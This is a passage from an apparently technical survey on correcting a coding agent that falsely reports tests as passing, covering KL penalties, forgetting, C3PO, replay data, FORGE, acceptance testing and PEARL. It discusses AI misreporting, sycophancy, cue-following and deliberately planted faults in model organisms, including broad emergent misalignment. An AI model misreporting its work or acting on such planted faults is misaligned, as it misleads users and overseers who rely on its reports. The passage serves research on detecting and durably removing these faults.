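A correction can remove most of a fault and still leave users worse off. Suppose a coding agent handles a million requests, and a correction targets 1,000 of them, 300 of which would otherwise end in a false test report. The correction prevents 270 of those false reports. But if the training also makes the agent's responses to 1% of the other 999,000 requests worse, it harms 9,990 responses, or 37 for every false report it prevents.

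If all harms counted equally, the correction would break even if it damaged 270 of the 999,000 requests, about 1 in 3,700. A false test report usually does more harm than a slightly duller explanation, but small side effects still matter when they reach so many requests, and they are hard to detect. At the break-even rate, a test of 1,000 unrelated prompts would find no damage about 76% of the time. The developer therefore can't count on catching the damage afterwards and has to limit it during training.

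A correction can damage the model's other behaviours in several ways. The model may forget a skill, for example by getting worse at Rust after a correction that used only Python. It may over-apply the correction and add doubts to a report that all 48 tests passed. Its character may also change unintentionally, much as ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins spread beyond the personality in which training had rewarded it. A benchmark of programming skill would probably detect the forgetting, but it could miss a change in character, such as an agent starting to apologise after every bug it fixes.

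### What a KL penalty can protect

The most common safeguard in reinforcement learning is the KL penalty, the charge for moving away from the original model. When the objective is the reward minus β times this penalty, the best possible trained model has a known form, which Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, use in their analysis:

new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

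Here Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The larger β is, the less the reward moves the model away from the original.

The model that MiRL started from made false claims about tests in 26.7% of attempts. If an attempt earns 1 for avoiding the fault and 0 otherwise, and β is 0.5, the good attempts get a weight of 0.733 × exp(2) = 5.416 and the faulty ones keep a weight of 0.267. The new failure rate is 0.267 / (5.416 + 0.267), or 4.7%. It would be 11.8% with β at 1, and reaching 1% would require a β of about 0.28. At 0.04, the value DeepSeek used, practically no failures remain at the optimum. These figures are only a guide, because real training usually stops before it reaches the optimum and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) also rescales the rewards.

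The formula also shows that, at the optimum, the penalty preserves the relative probabilities of responses that earn the same reward. If two honest reports earn the same reward, training multiplies their old probabilities by the same number. A model that used one wording twice as often as another would still do so after the correction.

A weak KL penalty removes more of the fault, but it also amplifies any distinctions in the reward that the developer didn't intend. Suppose the judge scores one harmless turn of phrase 0.1 higher than another. With the penalty coefficient β at 0.5, the odds of the first phrase relative to the second rise by a factor of exp(0.2), or about 1.22. With β at 0.04, they rise by a factor of exp(2.5), or about 12.

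### Where the penalty does not reach

Training computes the penalty only on the prompts it uses. If all of those prompts end in a test report, the penalty won't detect a change in how the model answers medical questions. The same weights produce both kinds of answer, so changing one can affect the other.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, make this point precisely. They prove that the loss of average reward on an old task is at most

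B × √(H × D / 2)

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and D is the average KL divergence per token between the old and new models. The important detail is that D has to be measured on the old task. A small divergence on the new task gives no such protection unless the two kinds of prompt are similar.

The bound is too loose to use as a guarantee. For answers of up to 1,000 tokens and rewards from 0 to 1, limiting the loss to one percentage point would require a D of 0.0000002. The developer can instead use the bound to decide where to measure.

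Luo and colleagues also tested the usual penalty. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that takes images as well as text, on five new reasoning tasks in turn. Its final average accuracy was 52.2% with the penalty on the current task and 48.5% without it. But the benefit wasn't consistent across the three model sizes they tried, and the penalty made the models learn less from each new task.

They assume that the developer no longer has data from the earlier tasks, so their own method, CPO, instead tracks which weights moved most during earlier training and discourages later training from moving them again. With a different underlying algorithm, CPO raised the final average from 55.9% to 67.3%. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave only 56.2%, so the choice of weights matters.

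A developer correcting its own model usually has other prompts. It can add ordinary requests to each training batch and compute the penalty on those too, which seems the simplest way to cover the gap. The requests need to come from many kinds of use, because the penalty won't cover any that are left out.

### C3PO and over-application

*RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) described the over-application problem early on. If a user tells a model not to use emojis in emails to their boss, the model should follow this only in those emails, but models trained with existing methods tended to apply such feedback too widely. The better a method made the model follow feedback where it applied, the more it changed the model's behaviour elsewhere.

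The C3PO method starts from a single sentence of feedback. In one example, the feedback asks the model to answer specific Python coding questions with only a code snippet. GPT-4 writes *in-scope* prompts, such as a request for a basic queue class in Python. It also writes *near-scope* prompts, which look related but call for the usual behaviour, such as a question about whether Python or Julia is more popular. The near-scope prompts serve the same purpose as contrast cases. *Out-of-scope* prompts, such as a question about the Haitian revolution, come from an existing collection.

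The model then answers every prompt as it normally would, and for the in-scope prompts it also revises its answer to follow the feedback. Training combines two losses. Direct preference optimization raises the probability of the revised answer relative to the original on in-scope prompts, and supervised fine-tuning trains the model to keep giving its original answers on all the others.

Stephan and colleagues tested this on Mistral-7B with 100 pieces of feedback, half written by them and half by GPT-4. The in-scope score below measures how much better the model followed the feedback than before, with a maximum of 1. The other score measures how much its behaviour changed on near-scope and out-of-scope prompts, where 0 is ideal.

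| Method | In-scope improvement | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| The same, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| Fine-tuning on the revised answers | 0.470 | 0.269 |
| The same, plus original answers elsewhere | 0.367 | 0.133 |
| Preference training on in-scope prompts only | 0.326 | 0.517 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 |

The C3PO paper's abstract reports a 30% reduction in overgeneralization. The drop is larger when C3PO is compared with putting the feedback in the prompt, from an average of 0.503 to 0.150, although C3PO also followed the feedback somewhat less well. The comparison with preference training alone is the most useful for a correction, because it shows what happens without the near-scope and out-of-scope data. Preference training alone changed the model's behaviour elsewhere more than any other method, and it was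 also the worst at following the feedback.

Stephan and colleagues also tried a stricter constraint on prompts where the feedback didn't apply. Instead of just training the model on one original answer to each prompt, they trained it to match its original probabilities for every token. This made the model considerably worse at following the feedback where it did apply. They suggest that the model may need to change slightly on other prompts too. A developer who puts a heavy KL penalty on ordinary requests may therefore find that the fault remains, and has to tune the penalty's strength by measuring both the fault and the model's other behaviours.

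The experiment mainly tests for over-application. Stephan and colleagues measured changes only in the behaviour that the feedback was about, so if C3PO had made Mistral worse at arithmetic, the scores wouldn't have shown it. Most of the feedback also concerned style, and a preference for fewer emojis is probably easier to confine than a tendency to make up results.

For the coding agent, a missing test runner would be in scope, a successful test run would be near-scope, and a request to explain a database query would be out of scope. With reinforcement learning, the reward can cover the first two because the developer knows what an accurate report is. There is no such reward for the query explanation, so the developer needs the KL penalty or the model's original answer as a reference to preserve that behaviour.

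### Why reinforcement learning tends to forget less

The choice of training method also affects how much the model forgets. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task they trained dozens of versions with different settings, some with SFT and some with GRPO without a KL penalty. They then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks.

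As the GRPO models improved on the new task, their scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed. The SFT models lost older abilities whenever they improved, most severely in mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses.

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one task and measured the average loss on the others, which included mathematics and two safety tests. For SFT, they used only the correct answers from a larger Llama model. The table gives the gain on the trained task, followed by the loss on the others, in percentage points, where a negative loss is an improvement.

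| Model and method | Following instructions | General knowledge | Arithmetic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | +25.2, loss 27.8 | +11.1, loss 38.5 | +25.5, loss 36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | +18.4, loss 3.4 | +14.6, loss −0.2 | +60.4, loss −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, SFT | +24.2, loss 5.6 | +9.4, loss 14.6 | +10.4, loss 29.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GRPO | +17.0, loss 0.2 | +8.4, loss 0.2 | +29.2, loss −0.3 |

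Both teams attribute the difference to *on-policy* data, meaning answers that the model itself produces during training. GRPO also differs from SFT in that it learns from wrong answers, so Shenfeld and colleagues tested the two factors separately. Training only on the model's own correct answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, while learning from both right and wrong answers written by other models caused about as much as SFT.

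The KL formula helps explain this. As β approaches 0, the best model is the original with its faulty answers removed and the rest kept in the same proportions. If 26.7% of the original's answers were faulty, the new model's KL divergence from it is −ln(0.733), or 0.31. If SFT instead makes the model always give one particular honest report, which the original gave once in a thousand attempts, the divergence is −ln(0.001), or 6.9. Both models are always honest, but the second has moved much further from the original. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that on-policy training with a reward of 0 or 1 converges to the model closest to the original among those that always earn a reward of 1, even without a KL penalty.

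Shenfeld and colleagues tested the idea on a small network that had learned to recognise pictures of clothes and handwritten digits. They then trained it only to tell even digits from odd ones, so it could call a 4 any even digit and still be right. The KL divergence from the original network on this new task explained 96% of the variation in how much it forgot about clothes. For the language models the figure was 71%. When they calculated which correct labels were closest to the original network's answers and used those for SFT, the network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. So SFT doesn't have to cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning if the answers it trains on are close to what the model would already produce.

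Sampling new answers from the model as it trains can reduce forgetting during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Chen and colleagues found that SFT on correct answers sampled once from the original model still caused severe forgetting. When they sampled new answers at the start of each pass through the data, the model forgot little or nothing and learned the task as well as with ordinary SFT. If a correction needs a round of SFT before reinforcement learning, refreshing the answers is a precaution that adds little work.

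Training a model on answers it didn't write may cause forgetting partly because of their style. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) uses a simple mathematical model of classification to show that SFT can cause forgetting even if every example is correct, because training also fits the examples' style. By this explanation, training the coding agent on honest reports written by another model would teach it that model's style as well as honesty. The analysis covers only one-token answers from a very simple model, so it supports the explanation but doesn't establish it for large models.

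### Challenges to the on-policy account

The two 2025 papers disagree about how well the KL divergence predicts forgetting. Across their experiments, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52, and among the SFT models a larger divergence didn't always mean more forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a negative correlation in some cases, though with only six models in each comparison. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared the internal circuits of Qwen2.5-3B before and after training. Reinforcement learning preserved more of them than SFT did, but the model learned the new task more slowly. A developer can use the KL divergence as a warning sign, but still needs to test the model's other abilities when the value is low.

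Luo and colleagues make the most direct challenge, arguing that earlier studies made reinforcement learning look safer than it is. Some of those studies used old datasets that the models had probably already seen, and others covered only a narrow range of tasks. On their five recent tasks, GRPO without a KL penalty averaged 59.3% accuracy when each task was tested just after training on it, but 48.5% after training on all five. Average accuracy on 11 outside benchmarks fell from 59.5% to 53.1%.

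A loss of that size would be unacceptable in a deployed model, but SFT did much worse in the same experiment. Its average on the five tasks fell from 62.8% to 40.3%, and its outside score fell to 44.9%. Reinforcement learning therefore caused a little under half as much forgetting. This supports preferring it but contradicts the idea that it causes hardly any forgetting.

A correction probably causes less forgetting than training on five new tasks in a row. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning caused more forgetting the further the new behaviour was from anything the model already did. A coding agent that already reports honestly in most attempts needs only a small change, but one that almost never does would need a larger change, which would probably do more damage to its other behaviours.

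Some developers have good example answers but no reliable reward. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) showed an example answer to a copy of the model and used that copy to guide training on the model's own attempts. This kept the training on-policy, and the model learned more and forgot less than with SFT. But *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) argues that on-policy data alone isn't enough to limit forgetting. If the guiding copy's preferences among equally successful answers differ from the original model's, training on those preferences causes extra drift, which the paper links to forgetting. This is a reason to prefer a simple accuracy reward for the coding agent where a program can supply one.

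### Replay data and A3's run on Llama

A3 mixes *replay data*, the model's earlier answers to ordinary requests, into the data for a correction so that training continues to cover the model's other behaviours. These answers may not be ideal, but they represent the behaviour users already see.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses a simplified model to explain why replay matters more for SFT than for reinforcement learning. If SFT uses only new examples, the optimal solution gives the old behaviour zero probability, but if a share λ of the examples are old, that probability is λ. This result exaggerates the danger for a real model, which can tell from the prompt whether to write a poem or a test report. In reinforcement learning with a suitable KL target, the objective already includes the old behaviour, and replay mainly helps when a small batch happens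 to contain none of it.

The amount of replay data a correction needs depends on the model. Zhang and colleagues used 15% replay data and 85% new cases, with hand-tuned settings, for their simpler comparison runs on Qwen-2.5-7B. With the same settings, Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU-Pro fell from 46% to 12%, which is close to guessing because most of the questions have ten options. Chen and colleagues also found that SFT damaged this Llama model more than a Qwen model of similar size, which makes the result less surprising.

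A3's fine-tuning agent avoided the collapse by giving 85% of the training budget to replay data. With only 15% left for the correction, most of the fault remained. The rate of sycophantic failures fell by just over 2 percentage points and the false-positive rate by just over 6.

Replay can also protect the model's character. *Emergent misalignment* is a broad change for the worse that follows fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as bad advice on one subject. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) compared ways to prevent this during fine-tuning. A KL penalty reduced the misalignment by about 95%, but according to the paper it could give disappointing results on unusual tasks. Mixing in carefully selected safety examples was the best method overall, though it led to incoherent answers more often than the penalty did. General examples worked better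 than ones from the same subject as the harmful data.

Correction data should be much less harmful than the data in those experiments, unless many cases are mislabelled, but the result on general examples still seems relevant. If the coding agent's replay data came only from programming sessions, they might preserve its coding skill but neither prevent nor reveal a change in how it talks to someone who is upset.

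### Patching a checkpoint or rerunning post-training

After the Llama run, Zhang and colleagues advise developers to add safety data to the general post-training set instead of training a finished model further. This means repeating post-training from the start with the new cases included.

An advantage of rerunning post-training is that the model learns to report tests honestly while it learns everything else, so every skill remains in the training data. A patch can protect those skills only through the sample of ordinary requests the developer chose to include. If the patch needs 85% replay data, the developer is already repeating much of post-training and has little room left for the correction.

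Rerunning training takes far more time and computation than patching an adapter, and is much harder to undo. It can also change every behaviour at once. The GPT-4o update that made the model sycophantic combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, and a rerun could also combine changes in unexpected ways. Businesses that built products around the old model's behaviour would have to test them again.

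The evidence for rerunning is also limited, since it comes from fine-tuning one 8-billion-parameter model, and Zhang and colleagues didn't try the rerun they recommend. Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts would probably have done less damage than this fine-tuning. For an urgent fault with a clear scope, such a patch seems the better first choice, and the same cases can go into the next model's post-training. Rerunning makes more sense if the patch keeps damaging other abilities or the fault affects much of what the model does.

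A model may also accumulate several patches. Stephan and colleagues trained separate low-rank adapters for two pieces of feedback and added them together. Across ten such pairs, the combined model followed both pieces of feedback about as well as the separate models had, with no extra change to its other behaviour. This is encouraging, but two style preferences are unlikely to conflict. A correction that teaches an agent to admit uncertainty could easily conflict with one that teaches it to stop asking needless questions, and twenty adapters may not combine as well as two.

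### FORGE and edits tied to one failure

Another way to limit side effects is to calculate a small change to the weights for each failure, as *FORGE* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does for toxic and biased text.

1. **Locate the failure.** The model continues a prompt while a classifier scores the text for toxicity after each token. When the score first passes a threshold, FORGE removes each of the last five tokens in turn to see which contributed most. It then tries the 30 likeliest tokens at that position and sorts them into toxic and acceptable choices.
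2. **Edit the weights.** One version of FORGE changes the model's output layer, which gives every possible next token a score. It looks for a small change that puts the likeliest acceptable token ahead of the main toxic ones. Another version edits layers in the middle of the network, and removes any part of the change that would affect how the model processes a sample of neutral text.
3. **Check the result.** The model generates the whole continuation again. FORGE keeps the edit only if overall toxicity hasn't risen beyond a small tolerance, and otherwise undoes it.

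The version that edits the output layer can offer a guarantee because the arithmetic there is simple. If **h** is the list of numbers that the rest of the network passes to the output layer, each token's score is the product of **h** and that token's row of weights **w**. FORGE requires

(**w** for the acceptable token − **w** for the toxic token) · **h** ≥ 0.1

With **h** fixed, this condition is linear in the weights, so a solver can satisfy it exactly or report that it can't. FORGE adds similar conditions to preserve the model's top choices on neutral prompts and in earlier repairs. The solver found a solution for every failure in the experiments.

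Hsu and colleagues tested both versions on five models, from GPT-2 to models with about 3 billion parameters. They used a few dozen prompts for the repairs and 1,886 others for the test. Gender bias, measured as the difference in toxicity between demographic groups, fell by 70.4% to 99.5%. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 0.1% to 20.4%.

Fine-tuning all the weights on the same prompts also reduced bias sharply, but it raised perplexity by 407% on GPT-2 and by 29,620% on the larger of two Llama models. Those models had largely lost the ability to write. In a fairer test on GPT-2, fine-tuning stopped once perplexity had risen too far. At the strictest setting, it reduced bias by 82.6% and raised perplexity by 22.9%. The version of FORGE that edits the middle layers did better on both measures, reducing bias by 94.1% and raising perplexity by 3.1%. The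 version that edits the output layer reduced bias by only 72.3%, but it raised perplexity by 7.4%.

FORGE looks most useful when a developer has only a few examples of a fault. In a further test on GPT-2, Hsu and colleagues varied the number of training prompts from 1 to 42. Both versions of FORGE gave stable results after a modest number of prompts, while fine-tuning a low-rank adapter gave erratic results throughout. None of the comparisons used reinforcement learning, so they don't show how FORGE would compare with a well-designed correction that did.

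The guarantee covers only the prompts that FORGE repaired, and the reduction on new prompts is only an experimental result. Perplexity on encyclopedia text is a weak test of side effects. It would reveal if a model could no longer write English, but probably not if it had become reluctant to discuss gender at all. The edits changed the affected weights by 2% to 10% overall, which isn't especially small.

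The coding agent's fault would be much harder to repair this way. FORGE could find the point where the agent writes that the tests passed and raise the probability of a more honest phrase there. The developer could add successful test runs to the conditions, so the agent could still report a pass when it had seen one. But the agent often needs to act differently many steps earlier, by running the tests again after its last edit. Changing one word in the final message wouldn't teach it to do that.

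## Testing the corrected model and making the correction last

After training a correction, the developer must decide whether to replace the old version with the new one. The acceptance test has six steps, ordered so that a bad version fails before the developer spends much on testing it or it reaches many users.

1. Measure the failure rate on kinds of case that the training left out.
2. Measure the false-positive rate on contrast cases.
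3. Compare general capability with that of the old version.
4. Run an open-ended audit for faults that nobody listed in advance.
5. Replay past traffic with the corrected model.
6. Release the model to a small share of users before everyone else.

The developer should write down the pass mark for each step before seeing any results, because it's easy to find excuses for a near miss. Every step should also use the exact weights that will be deployed. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, found that merging low-rank adapters into a model's 16-bit weights changed the results of 48 of 51 trained models by more than a tolerance they had set beforehand.

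### Unseen cases and contrast cases

Gupta and colleagues' main experiment shows why the first two steps matter. They studied models that change their answer to a multiple-choice question because of a *cue*, such as "I believe the answer is B". They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with four kinds of consistency training, which teaches a model to answer the same way with and without the cue. In training, the cue always came before the question.

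All four methods made both models follow the trained kind of cue less often. The improvement was smaller for five other kinds of cue, and it also depended on where the cue appeared in the prompt. When the cue came at the end, two of the methods reduced cue-following by less than a tenth. If every training case for the coding agent had put the missing test runner just before the report, a comparable test would put it early in a long session.

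Gupta and colleagues also tested cues that named the right answer. In seven of the eight combinations of model and method, the influence of correct cues fell by 1.10 to 1.36 times as much as the influence of wrong ones. The models had learned to give cues less weight without learning to judge whether they were right. About a fifth of the training cues were correct, but the training still favoured ignoring every cue. A test with only wrong cues would not have shown this.

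A low failure rate can also have a trivial cause. After one kind of training, Gemma answered D to 54% of questions that had no cue. A model that favours D this way can seem to resist any cue that names another letter. The developer should therefore check what the model does when it doesn't fail.

### General capability

Small losses of ability are hard to measure, but giving both versions of the model the same questions helps. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference question by question, because much of the uncertainty comes from which questions are in the test, and this affects both versions alike.

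Suppose both versions answer 70% of 1,000 questions correctly, and one is right and the other wrong on only 6% of the questions. If the developer treats the two scores as unrelated, the margin of error on the difference is about 4.0 points. Comparing the versions question by question reduces it to 1.5 points. Getting the margin down to one point would take about 2,300 questions with this paired comparison and about 16,000 without it. Pairing therefore makes a target like A3's, a loss of no more than 1%, much more practical to check.

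### Open-ended audit and replay

In an open-ended audit, a judge reads the model's answers without a list of faults and describes anything that looks wrong. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried this on 15 models. Each model answered 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations, and GPT-5.4 judged the answers. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that audits models through simulated conversations. The open-ended audit and Petri ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order.

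The agreement is surprising because Petri looks for serious misconduct, while most WildChat conversations are short and ordinary. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both scores may mainly reflect common weaknesses, such as complying too readily. If so, a good overall score is weak evidence that a model has no rare, serious faults. To check a correction, it would be more useful to compare the judge's descriptions of the original and corrected models and look for problems that appear only in the corrected one.

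Replaying past traffic helps measure how common such problems are. When a misbehaviour's real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, Williams and colleagues predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. Their estimates of the rates themselves were less reliable, and for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay environment and the real service, so a developer should replay the same conversations with both the old and the corrected model. Those differences then affect both models, and much of their effect should cancel out when the results are compared.

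Replay is less suited to agents because it adds only one reply. The coding agent would write a test report only if the replay started just before one. Public chats are also an especially poor substitute here. When Sheahan and Carroll used WildChat to predict real rates, their errors were about 37 times larger for the faults most closely related to agents than for the others.

### Staged release

The developer can then use the corrected version for a random 1% of sessions and keep the old one for the rest. Both versions should run at the same time. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more while one model was in service than between that model and the next, partly because system prompts changed. A developer who compared this month with last month could therefore credit the correction with an unrelated improvement.

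At 10 million sessions a day, 1% is 100,000 sessions. If the old version makes a false report in 1 of every 20,000 sessions, it should make about five a day in a group that size. If the new version were no better, the chance of a day without any would be less than 1%. The developer can then expand the release in steps, keeping the old version ready in case something goes wrong. Williams and colleagues also rerun the same measurements and audit after release, which shows whether the earlier predictions were right.

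### What a clean result proves

Suppose the corrected agent makes no false reports in *n* independent trials. If its true failure rate is *f*, the chance of this is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *f* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *f*) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. When *f* is small, ln(1 − *f*) is very close to −*f*, so

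*f* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the *rule of three*, 300 trials without a failure put the failure rate below about 1%, and showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 such trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug regulators use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial.

A model has to be far better than the target to pass such a test reliably. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would still fail at least once in 30,000 trials about 26% of the time. One failure raises the upper limit to about 4.7/*n*, so the developer would need about 47,000 trials in total, with no second failure. Starting again and reporting only the clean run would make the limit invalid. If the judge catches only 84% of failures, as OpenAI's deception monitor did, the limit for a run with no detected failures is 3/(0.84*n*), and the test needs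 about 35,700 trials.

A test that finds no failures also doesn't show that the correction helped. For example, in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to compare secret tokens without leaking information through timing. Two thousand attempts typically produced no failures before or after the fine-tuning, and it took a few hundred thousand to show that the failure rate had fallen.

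Their method, ALE, makes the failure common, measures it there and works back to the rare rate. It takes the change that fine-tuning made to each token's log-probability and applies it in reverse:

log *p*_α = log *p*_old + α(log *p*_old − log *p*_new) − log *Z*

*Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, 0 gives the old one, and positive values go further in the wrong direction. Suppose the odds of a bad token were 1 to 1,000 in the old model and are 1 to 10,000 in the new one. Each increase of 1 in α multiplies the odds by 10, so at α = 2 they are 1 to 10, which a few hundred samples are enough to measure. For a whole answer, the odds follow this pattern only approximately, so ALE estimates the slope from the failures it samples.

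Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of a direct measurement. ALE could estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000 using at most about 1,000 labelled attempts. A developer has the token probabilities that ALE needs. However, Reichherzer and colleagues tested it on short pieces of code, and the rate of false reports at the end of a 90-step session would be much harder to estimate.

### Repeated attempts are not independent

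The rule of three requires independent trials, and repeated attempts at the same case aren't independent. Tian and colleagues measured each error in their MiRL experiment with 16 attempts from each of 20 failure prefixes, or 320 attempts in total. But all 16 attempts from one prefix share the same repository, history and error message, so if the agent handles the situation well once, it will probably do so again.

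Survey statisticians measure this with the *design effect*, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives as

1 + ρ(*m* − 1)

where *m* is the number of attempts per prefix and ρ is the correlation between attempts from the same prefix. Dividing 320 by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent attempts.

| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent attempts |
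|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 320 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 8.5 | 38 |
| 1 | 16 | 20 |

If all 320 attempts were clean and independent, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 0.9%. If the agent either always failed or always succeeded from a given prefix, the attempts would amount to only 20 clean trials, and the upper limit would be 14%.

The correlation in Tian and colleagues' data could be anywhere in this range. If ρ were 0.2, the margin of error on their 8.1% rate of false claims about tests would be about 6 points, compared with 3 if the attempts were independent. On one reading test where many questions shared a passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. The drop from 26.7% to 8.1% is probably too large to be due to chance, especially if both models started from the same prefixes.

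The remedy is to use more prefixes and fewer attempts from each. In Miller's example, where the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, repeats can reduce the variance by at most two-thirds. By the same formula, 80 prefixes with four attempts each would give a third of the variance of 20 prefixes with 16. A few repeats still help to identify which cases fail. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that for Llama 3.1 8B, the verdict from a single response disagreed with the majority verdict from 20 responses on about 7.5% of prompts.

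The software library *evalci* (2026) calculates margins of error by resampling whole groups, which is the right approach here. Each group should contain all the variations of one original case, as well as repeats of the same prompt. This makes it very hard to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 with synthetic cases, because 30,000 variations on 50 hypotheses provide much less evidence than 30,000 independent situations would. Evidence for a rate that low has to come mostly from real traffic.

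### Why corrections wear off

Further training can undo the correction even in a model that passes every step. The developer may train the model for a new skill, or a customer may fine-tune it for their own product. A correction's *durability* is how well it persists through such training.

The data used for the correction affect how well it survives later training. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that later SFT on harmless data can erase a trained behaviour, but that the behaviour survives better if the original training included some of the model's own ordinary answers. This is another reason to use replay data. Varied data also seem to help. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), adapters trained repeatedly on the same mathematics solutions did worse than the original model after later unrelated training.

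### How PEARL trains recovery

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes training the model to recover after it has started to misbehave. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the model little practice at this, because once a correction starts to work, the model behaves well from the beginning in nearly all new rollouts. If later training makes it start misbehaving again, it may keep misbehaving.

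Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (PEARL) was tested on two model organisms. The first learned to follow a planted cue by training on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 80% of which included a cue naming a wrong answer, such as a claim that an MIT researcher had given the answer as E. The second learned to write insecure code, which made it misaligned more broadly. For example, it might suggest expired medications to a user who said they were bored.

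PEARL works as follows.

1. The faulty model answers each training prompt 50 times, and a judge or a program keeps the answers that show the fault.
2. At each training step, every prompt gets three starting points. One is empty, as in ordinary training, and the other two are stretches of saved faulty answers, cut off at random points.
3. The model being corrected writes several continuations from each starting point. Only the new text earns a reward and affects the weights.
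4. Training compares each continuation with others from the same starting point, and skips any group whose rewards are practically equal.

In the cue-following experiment, a continuation scored 1 for the correct answer and −1 for the planted one, and PEARL discarded any continuation that gave another answer. For broad misalignment, GPT-4o-mini scored how well each continuation fitted human values.

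The objective that training maximises is

*J*(θ) = average of [π_θ(*y* | *x*, *s*) / π_old(*y* | *x*, *s*) × *A*(*y*)] − β × KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

where *x* is the prompt, *s* is the stretch of faulty answer (or nothing) and *y* is the continuation. The fraction is the continuation's probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the model wrote it. *A* is the advantage, and the last term is the usual KL penalty, measured from a reference model. In words, training makes a continuation more likely if it did better than others from the same starting point. The formula is nearly the same as for GRPO, and the main difference is that *s* isn't always empty. He and colleagues set β to 0 for the cue-following runs, so there the penalty had no effect.

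Comparing each continuation only with others from the same starting point gives recovery more weight. Suppose all four continuations from an empty start are correct, but only one of the four that begin partway into a faulty answer recovers. Within its own group, that continuation gets an advantage of +1.73. If training pooled all eight, that continuation would get only +0.77, the same as each of the easy successes.

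### Results on GPT-OSS-20B

The cue-following rate is the share of questions on which the model answers correctly without a cue but chooses the wrong answer suggested by the cue when it is present. Training the cue-following fault into GPT-OSS-20B raised this rate from 26.1% to 70.3%. He and colleagues then corrected the model in several ways. To test whether the corrections lasted, they retrained it on the data that had taught the fault or on unrelated mathematics and programming problems.

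| Method | After the correction | After 2,000 examples that reteach the fault | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

The last column matters most to an ordinary developer, who has no reason to reteach the fault deliberately. Harmless training roughly doubled the rate for every method, but PEARL's rate stayed below the other methods' starting rates. These rates are based on the roughly 115 questions that the model answered correctly without a cue, so the gap between 2.0% and 5.9% is only four or five questions, although the averages cover three training runs. The gap after reteaching is more convincing, at about 16 questions.

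PEARL also used up to three times as many rollouts as GRPO. When GRPO generated eight rollouts per prompt instead of four, its rate after reteaching was "over 20%", which may be close to PEARL's 21.8%. At eight continuations per starting point, PEARL was more durable than GRPO, but it again used more rollouts in total. The cue-following results therefore don't show how much of PEARL's advantage comes from the saved failures and how much from the extra rollouts.

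For broad misalignment, He and colleagues ran a comparison with equal numbers of rollouts. The model with the planted fault gave misaligned answers 29.5% of the time. The reteaching data was the 6,000 insecure programs that had caused the fault, used three times over. Some versions began with a short SFT warm-up.

| Method | After the correction | After 18,000 reteaching examples |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3.8% | 14.8% |
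| GRPO with warm-up | 3.2% | 6.3% |
| PEARL with warm-up | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| GRPO without warm-up, 24 rollouts per prompt | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| PEARL without warm-up, 24 rollouts per prompt | 0.1% | 0.1% |

PEARL still outperformed GRPO in the equal comparison, but GRPO did far better there than in the version with warm-up. A developer who already uses GRPO could probably gain much of the durability by skipping an unnecessary warm-up and sampling more.

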